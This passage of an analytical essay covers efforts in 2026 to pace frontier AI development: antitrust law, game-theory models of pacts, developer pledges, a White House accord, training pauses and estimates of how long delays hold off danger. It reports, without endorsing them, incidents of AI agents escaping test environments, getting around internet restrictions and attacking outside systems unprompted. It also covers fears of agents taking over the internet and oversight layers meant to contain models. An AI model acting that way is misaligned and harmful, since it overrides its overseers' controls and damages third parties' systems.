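The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects much joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. Joint safety tests would probably qualify, but a pause probably would not, because the law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, expire after a limited time and are open to review.

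Limiting damages could matter a good deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers that hold back get 5 each instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of losing a lawsuit over the pact. With treble damages, each developer's expected cost is 0.6 times its customers' loss, so the pact is worth signing only if that loss is below about 3.3. With single (actual) damages, the limit rises to 10.

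A waiver would go further by removing liability for certain conduct altogether. Congress did this in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, which would protect the exchange of "information or assistance" for dealing with the risks of frontier models. In August 2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) backed a proposed bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

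Whether an antitrust waiver helped developers coordinate the pace of development would depend on its wording. The phrase "information or assistance" clearly covers a warning about a dangerous ability, but much less clearly covers a promise to stop training. A waiver limited to conversations would let developers discuss a slowdown but not necessarily agree on one.

The legally safest route is for the government to set the limits, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes speed limits meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would also bind developers that refused to join a pact, and a regulator could penalize violators. The drawback is that legislation takes time, and Felstead called it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

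Most of the Chamber's panel opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The respondents were anonymous and the Chamber, a business lobby, gave no count, so the result is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is. One respondent preferred guidance because agencies can revise it more easily than Congress can revise a statute. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly. A third supported an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope. The panel also expressed some doubt about whether the current agencies would do the job well.

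A US waiver would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions limits on "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. A pause might not meet these conditions, since its purpose is to delay one kind of progress. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has said that competition reduces the risks of AI, and has also raised the need for regulation, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

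### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some of the most useful coordination for pacing was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which he said the government would not have to join. His case is strongest for joint limits on the rate of progress, where the legal risk is greatest and one company acting alone achieves little.

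Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also promised to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. A company can do that without an agreement with its rivals, and it can share most safety research at low risk. Altman is right about this kind of work, but that does not show that the companies could agree on a speed limit without legal protection.

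Critics suspect the companies want a waiver for commercial reasons. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which seems to go beyond Amodei's narrow waiver.

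Karpf objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race and should not decide how fast everyone develops AI. The leading company does have more to gain than its rivals from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. That is a good reason to let someone else set the limit, though it doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules that suit it, often at the expense of smaller competitors. This worry differs from the one about cartels, because a private pact binds only its members and leaves a start-up free to overtake them, whereas a law that requires expensive audits binds the start-up too. Legislation therefore answers the cartel objection but strengthens the capture objection,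 though exempting small developers would help.

I think either objection is better judged by the pact's terms than by whether executives are sincere, because a sincere company and a greedy one could propose the same pact. A pact is easier to defend as a safety measure if an outsider decides when it starts and ends, it expires unless renewed, and its members never discuss prices or customers. These conditions would need to be enforced, since one of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

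### A pact that no court will enforce

Courts will not enforce a restraint that the Sherman Act forbids. If a developer broke an unlawful pact, its partners could not get a judge to stop its training run, and trying would mean describing their own agreement in public. This is a serious problem for Han and colleagues' suggestion to back pledges with legal contracts. It also affects bonds that take effect only if both developers post them, because such bonds are an agreement between competitors about how fast to work. A developer that forfeited its bond could ask a court to return the money, and a bond it expects to recover will not deter it.

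Members of an unlawful pact therefore have to enforce it themselves, mainly by threatening to resume racing. Legal risk also weakens that threat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer that breaks the pact gains 2.2 at once and loses 2 in every later generation of models. If the pact also exposes each member to expected legal costs of 1 per generation, breaking it ends those costs, so the developer loses only 1 in each later generation. For the pact to hold, developers must then value the next generation's payoff at 69 percent or more of the same payoff now, up from 52 percent.

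Keeping the pact secret would not solve the antitrust problem. Inspectors and whistleblowers could not work openly. The Justice Department also offers leniency to the first member of a criminal cartel to confess, so a member that wanted to leave would have a reason to report the others.

Developers can still make some enforceable commitments, as long as they make them separately. A company can sign a contract, which a court can enforce, giving an evaluator access to its records. It could also post a bond by itself. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that binds itself alone gets a payoff of 0.8 when its rival races. If it protects itself by making its bond conditional on a matching one from the rival, a plaintiff can call that condition an offer to the rival.

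## What developers have promised one another and what they did

No public agreement between frontier developers limits how fast any of them may work. They have made promises one at a time, some to rivals and more to governments or the public. If the theory is right, we would expect promises that are easy to keep to spread readily, whether or not anyone means them. We would also expect developers to attach conditions to promises that are hard to keep and, if nobody can check those promises, to weaken them as keeping them gets harder.

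### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the most generous promise, which was to stop competing with a careful rival that nears artificial general intelligence first and to help it instead. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI decides for itself when a rival qualifies, so others can't easily show that it has broken the promise. In September 2026, Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI was still competing with it.

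Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023 to support safety research and share good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. None of this commits a member to slow down, so the Forum could operate successfully even if every member were racing.

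The commitments that sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 went further, at least on paper. The companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and name the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, so about two in five signatories had not kept the promise to publish, which anyone can check. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and mostly runs its own tests.

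Companies' individual pause pledges have come to depend more on what their rivals do. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever other companies did. A 2024 revision allowed it to relax those safeguards if a rival developed equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, and OpenAI adopted a similar clause in 2025. By 2026, in the pledge that Lawfare reported, the pause itself depended on verified restraint by other frontier developers.

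Such conditions protect a developer from holding back alone, but they let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. If a pledge lapses as soon as any of five rivals races, and each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the pledge has only a 59 percent chance of surviving.

### Conditions in June, a petition in July

In June 2026 Anthropic argued for a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic would not have to stop until the others agreed. OpenAI also called for others to act first. In a report published the same week, it argued that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

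In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories did not promise to do anything themselves. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. The theory recommends public pledges for this purpose. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

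The signatories had different slowdowns in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that the world must slow down to survive. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes another signatory, Dean W. Ball, who wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. In Ball's view, a developer that doubled its speed when it could have tripled it would be pacing itself. Rivals that all sincerely promised to pace themselves could therefore still accuse one another of cheating.

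### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarized a Bloomberg report that Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. Since the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the internet. He thought that if pacing gave developers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could use the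 time to greatly reduce the danger.

The plan had three steps, with stricter conditions on the steps that demanded more. Anthropic committed to the first, embedded evaluators, without waiting for other developers. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, they would coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's. Only the last two steps would limit the speed of development, and Anthropic did not commit to taking either unilaterally.

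Altman replied the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. He did not say how much or for how long OpenAI would slow down, or whether it would do so if others did not.

The other endorsers committed to less, and none set the terms of a slowdown. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk backed the call. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, also lists Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who agreed within hours, and names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a dissenter.

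The replies show that a promise can spread, since Altman matched the evaluators within a day. But, as in Aumann's stag hunt, they cannot show who intended to hold back. Two of the companies also had particular reasons to want their rivals to slow down. Anthropic was ahead and would have kept its lead, and OpenAI had already paused some of its own training in August.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Musk and Nvidia's Huang. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

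- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the people running the controls and both sets of auditors

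A developer could satisfy all four while working at full speed. That may explain why Huang, who had opposed the call to slow down, could sign alongside Amodei. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss something stricter.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Outsiders may learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning how much the auditor can examine.

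### A law for everyone and 14 days for Anthropic

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies whose models passed certain capability thresholds would have to improve safety and security to match.

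The new element was a rule that a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wanted to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thought might become possible soon.

Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long if the law imposed it on everyone, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition affects a careful developer. Parekh notes that Amodei called Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company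 could abandon the 14-day wait without breaking its word.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, because the limits would "evolve". That is too harsh on the safeguard requirement, which could stop a developer that lacked safeguards, but only if someone other than the developer judged the evidence.

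By early December no rival appeared to have adopted Anthropic's wait. The two companies had proposed different limits, one on when a developer may use a new model and the other on how capable models may become. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had reported in October that Altman described to employees three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be hard. If all of them wanted to hold back, they would only need to choose a common standard, which they could do by talking. But any developer that did not want to hold back could use an argument over standards to delay.

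### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it paused some training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*; ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*). The security improvements that followed were insufficient, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. On 20 September another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access, and five days later OpenAI announced a second pause. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI would abandon the training run in question and start a new one. By 23 October OpenAI was resuming frontier training, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

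Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. The main delay is to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason | What continued |
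|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training | An escaped model | Other training |
| OpenAI, from 25 September | Training and testing of its newest generation of models | A second escape | ChatGPT and services for software developers |
| Anthropic, November to January at least | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment work | Other research |
| Anthropic, from November | General release of new frontier models | Better safeguards against misuse | Sales of existing models |
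| Anthropic, after each frontier model | Using it to improve future models for 14 days | A limit on self-improvement | Safety research with the new model, and all research with older ones |

OpenAI's pauses were real, but they are poor evidence that promises work, because the first came before Amodei's essay and both followed security failures that a company racing for its own profit would also want to fix. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. Outsiders have only his word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November, though the METR staff working inside the company might be able to confirm it.

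Moving staff is harder to fake than a promise and slower to reverse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. In the same period, the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. OpenAI delayed going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

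Releases have continued without a gap. In November Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Developers may finish a model months before selling it, so these releases do not prove that training continued at full speed, and any slowdown that began in the autumn might not show in release dates until 2027.

Figures on computing power would not settle the question either. Chip sales show how much capacity companies have bought, but not how much of it they use to train new models, serve customers or test for safety.

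Whether a company has slowed down also depends on what its progress is compared with. METR's findings in November suggested that AI was making Anthropic's research nearly twice as fast. Suppose a company works at double speed but stops for six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter. In the other seven weeks it does what used to take fourteen, so it makes less progress than it could have without stopping, but still slightly more than it made in a quarter before AI began to help.

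### How much time the delays buy

In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Parekh reports that his reason was that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This reflects how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but the effect on everyone else depends on how much later dangerous AI arrives as a result.

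Lifland (2026) estimated this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and those for the waiting periods assume that developers apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
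|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining, by contrast, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect.

Gould and Bostock (2026) reached similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

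The delays from waiting to use each new model add up over several generations, but the total is still small. Suppose four generations of models remain before superintelligence, and each new model makes research twice as fast as the last. During a 60-day wait, researchers keep using the older model and work at half the speed the new one would allow, so they lose 30 days of progress. Over four generations they lose 120 days. If each wait is 14 days, they lose 28 days in total.

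By these estimates, even the longer wait falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland is less dismissive and sees some value in practising the technique, but would prefer a longer wait and an early pause in AI research.

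If these figures are roughly right, the pretraining delay is a poor trade. It may use up a large part of Anthropic's lead and postpone danger by a few days, whereas the 14-day wait postpones it longer for what looks like a smaller sacrifice. Developers that want an alliance would do well to start with the measures that delay danger most relative to the lead they give up. The figures may understate the value of the pretraining delay, though, if the security work done in the meantime prevents a theft or an escape.

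### Could a few leaders simply agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether coordination is as difficult as people assume. She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and that they are rich, powerful and clever. She asked whether the four, if they decided together to pause, could really not win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify and enforce the pause. She also asked what prevented them from talking to China's leader. She thought they were not trying as hard as they could.

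September provided a partial test. All four publicly agreed within hours that development should slow down, although earlier that summer Scientific American had quoted a doubter who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Agreeing in principle was as easy as Grace supposed, but eleven weeks later the four had not agreed on a joint limit.

One explanation is that the four could not simply decide to slow down. ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump among the obstacles, and antitrust law makes private talks about a pause risky. The four also do not control Meta or any Chinese developer. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal would probably have to include China. If OpenAI's position in June was sincere, it also believes that a few executives should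 not set the pace of AI, even if they can.

Grace's argument still holds against some of these replies. The four developers could have asked the Justice Department to review a specific plan, or each could have announced its own waiting period. Only Anthropic is known to have announced one. The public record cannot show whether the others were unable or unwilling to go further.

Instead of an agreement, Amodei prefers what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and recruits who choose the company for that reason tell the employers they turned down. Amodei says that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the game, a developer then gains something from restraint even if its rivals race. This should work best for practices that set a developer back less than the recruits help it, and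 hosting an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several months of lead.

Amodei concedes that the method works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into both races, and thinks the "top" is still far from safe. He also suspects that some applicants praise a practice to get hired by Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care about it.

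### Whose interests the promises serve

Some critics think the promises are mainly good for business. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's call in June came days after it confidentially filed to go public and soon after a funding round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf also argues that all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

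Others, many once close to Anthropic, complain that it is helping to cause the danger it warns about. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

Investors' reaction fits the commercial reading only loosely. The shares rose by 7 or 8 percent on the morning Anthropic announced its delay, when they should have fallen if investors had expected the delay to make it lose the race. But investors may have been reacting to other news, including rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or they may have thought that better security would protect the company's value. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*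 that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages, though neither appears to have quantified them.

A promise can be credible even when it serves the interests of whoever makes it. In a stag hunt, each player keeps its word because it benefits from doing so. The more serious weakness of Anthropic's steps is that they bind only Anthropic, and only for as long as it chooses. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay beyond January if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. If Anthropic does so while OpenAI trains its next model, it will be making a sacrifice that a company determined to win the race would avoid. If it ends the delay in January, outsiders will need its evaluators to tell them whether the work was finished or the company was unwilling to wait longer.
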